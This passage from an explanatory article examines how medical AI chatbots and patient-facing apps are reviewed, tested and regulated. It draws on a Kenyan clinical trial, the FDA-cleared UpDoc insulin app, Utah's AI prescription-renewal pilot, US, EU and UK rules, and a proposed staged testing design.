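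The trial also shows how people respond to a model's warnings. AI Consult issues a red alert when it classifies something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (20%), partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases in which the officer fully followed the advice, the other 521 involved setting aside some or all of it.

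The Kenyan officers erred mostly by neglecting sound advice, and training people to be more sceptical of AI could make this kind of failure worse. Critics of human review usually worry instead about automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. That is also a plausible danger when errors are rare. At the rate in the Kenyan trial, a clinician would see about 23 other alerts for every one that was unsafe or inappropriate, which makes it hard to stay watchful.

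### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer reading a transcript can't see symptoms that the patient never mentioned, or whether the application would answer the same message differently another time. If an application sends 60% of patients with the same message to hospital and tells the rest to wait, each reviewer sees only one of the two answers. The reviewer may recognise a wrong answer, but only repeated tests can reveal how often the application gives it.

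These limitations affect what doctors can fairly be held responsible for. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers have lobbied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for how safely these products perform, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the products. The argument is convincing for faults such as run-to-run variation, which a developer can test by sending the same message 1,000 times, unlike a doctor in a clinic. It is less convincing when a doctor has the relevant facts and ignores an obvious error.

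Review also takes time. In the Boston study, a physician watched every conversation live, which is reasonable in a safety study but would save a clinic no time. Consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, although the tool made them slightly longer overall. Agweyu and colleagues still think the tool could save money, because the model cost about $0.04 per patient and antibiotic costs fell by about $0.15. They note, however, that running the full system would cost more.

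A service could save time by sending reviewers only the cases where the model reports low confidence. This depends on the model reporting lower confidence when it is wrong. In the January 2026 test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so filtering by it would have sent reviewers almost a random sample.

### An insulin app and an automated prescription service

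In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker describes it as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. A health professional sets the insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

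This design removes run-to-run variation from the most dangerous step, because the algorithm always gives the same dose for the same inputs. But the algorithm can't correct a wrong input. If the app records a spoken "fifteen" as "fifty", the algorithm will calculate the dose from fifty.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the evidence for the clearance. The 510(k) route is for devices that resemble one already on the market. UpDoc's maker submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely, but no clinical study. The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the company may make later and how it must test them. The company may, for example, add languages or new ways to enter data, but each change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, pass every automated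 test and produce no errors in unit conversion.

Utah's pilot gives software more independence. Under a January 2026 agreement, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the system is not allowed to issue new prescriptions, change treatments or handle controlled substances.

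The pilot reduces supervision in stages. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, explains that a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, clinicians review the decisions only afterwards. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician at Doctronic.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), or roughly one in 15. Not all of these renewals would necessarily have been dangerous, but without prior review they would have gone to a pharmacy. The 91% agreement rate is also hard to interpret, because it could result from careful checking or from approving nearly everything.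 Planting known errors among the requests would show how carefully the physicians checked. The state has begun an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the program at once. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. The sample is also small. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1.2% (by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of patients). But delay also causes harm, since a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine that works.

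State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). By October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### The rules in the United States

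The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, but this exemption does not cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to programs for patients and carers if they meet the definition of a device. It is often unclear whether a general chatbot meets that definition.

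In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A law firm's analysis, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the discussion paper leaves this question open. The discussion paper has no legal force, and Covington says formal policy could be months or years away.

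The FDA proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs the user and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting a cream for a poison ivy rash would rank low, and telling someone whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies apply for clearance, adds that attaching "talk to your doctor" to an application's advice doesn't lower its risk. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients can't check its output.

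The tests under consideration match the faults in patient-care applications closely:

| Fault | What the FDA's proposed tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Failing to ask | Follow-up questions and premature closure |
| Prompt dependence | Paraphrases and changes in the order of the information |
| Non-reproducibility | Repeated runs |
| Misread numbers | Unit conversions and implausible values |
| Wrong urgency | Too much escalation, too little, and false reassurance |

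These tests would apply to the finished product that patients use, not to the underlying model alone, so a company could not rely on its supplier's benchmark scores. The proposal lacks a pass mark. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss how developers should derive acceptance criteria for software whose output varies. Without such criteria, a company could run a message 20 times, get three different dispositions and still not know whether it had failed.

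How to handle model updates is also unsettled. A company could agree on a plan for changes in advance, as UpDoc did, and repeat the original tests after each update. This is harder when another company supplies the model and changes it without warning. The FDA has asked for suggestions on how device makers could detect such changes.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of a product, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but monitoring finds those failures only after patients have received bad advice. It also works poorly for advice about how urgently to seek care unless the company follows up with patients, since many failures can't be detected from the conversation alone.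 Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. As of early December 2026, then, the United States has no general rule requiring medical chatbots to show that their answers are repeatable.

### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

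European law also classifies software by its purpose. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (Knott, Krebs and Kerscher, 2026) explains that under the Medical Device Regulation, a tool counts as a device if it serves diagnosis, treatment or clinical decisions, while administrative tools usually do not. An application that its maker sells for triage would clearly count. A general chatbot that people ask about chest pain is harder to classify, as it is in the United States.

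The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Makers must document how the system works, manage the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. This comes close to a repeatability requirement, but it sets no limit on how often an answer may change. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment unless the maker planned for it in the original one. These duties do not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

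In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. National Health Service safety standards also require suppliers of health software, and the organisations that deploy it, to assess its hazards. None of these rules sets a specific test for whether a chatbot gives the same advice when asked the same question twice.

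A patient in any of the three places can therefore use a general chatbot for triage even though no regulator has assessed it for that purpose. The narrow insulin app, whose dosing can't vary, received more official scrutiny than a general chatbot that might answer the same patient's questions about insulin.

### What an adequate test would contain

A test before release should start with a fixed version of the finished product, including its hidden instructions and safety software.

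The first stage of testing can be automatic. Suppose a developer writes 200 cases, words each in five equivalent ways and sends every message ten times, which produces 10,000 replies. The analysis must treat these as a test of 200 cases, not 10,000 independent patients. The developer should also add cases that differ from the originals in one important medical fact, to check that the advice changes when it should. The results should include the worst cases as well as the average, because an application that failed the same four emergencies every time would still score 98% if it passed the other 196 cases.

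The second stage needs real users, since simulated ones predicted the Oxford results poorly. Researchers would randomly assign people with new symptoms to the application or to their usual sources, with a safeguard for emergencies, and record what they decide to do. To judge those decisions, someone has to establish what was wrong with each person. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a strong method at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined and treated the patients whose care plans they assessed, without knowing which plans had been prepared with an LLM's help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This avoids relying on notes that may leave out the deciding fact.

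Such designs are still rare. Knott and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in healthcare, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

The third stage is to look for harm after the conversation. Researchers should define harm in advance, contact every participant, and count both unnecessary hospital visits and delayed care. The Kenyan trial shows that this is feasible, since it lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700 patients over 14 days. People who download an app would be harder to follow than people who visit a clinic.

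Even a large trial will miss rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that an application mishandles fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 emergencies with no failures. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Monitoring after release is therefore necessary, but it can't replace the first two stages, which would expose common faults at much lower risk. After each model update, the developer should repeat the automatic stage, and also the user study if the update changes how the application converses.

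Reporting guidelines are less demanding than this. CHART, a 2025 checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, recommends that researchers identify the model and version and report their prompts and the dates of their queries. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, covers studies of LLMs in healthcare more broadly. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials, includes items on the version of the system and any analysis of its errors. All three make studies easier to check and repeat, but they govern only what researchers disclose. A study can follow its checklist while sending each message once, in one wording, with no patients involved. It would then miss three of the faults that matter most to patients: answers that change when a message is repeated, answers that change when it is reworded, and failures that arise in dialogue with patients.
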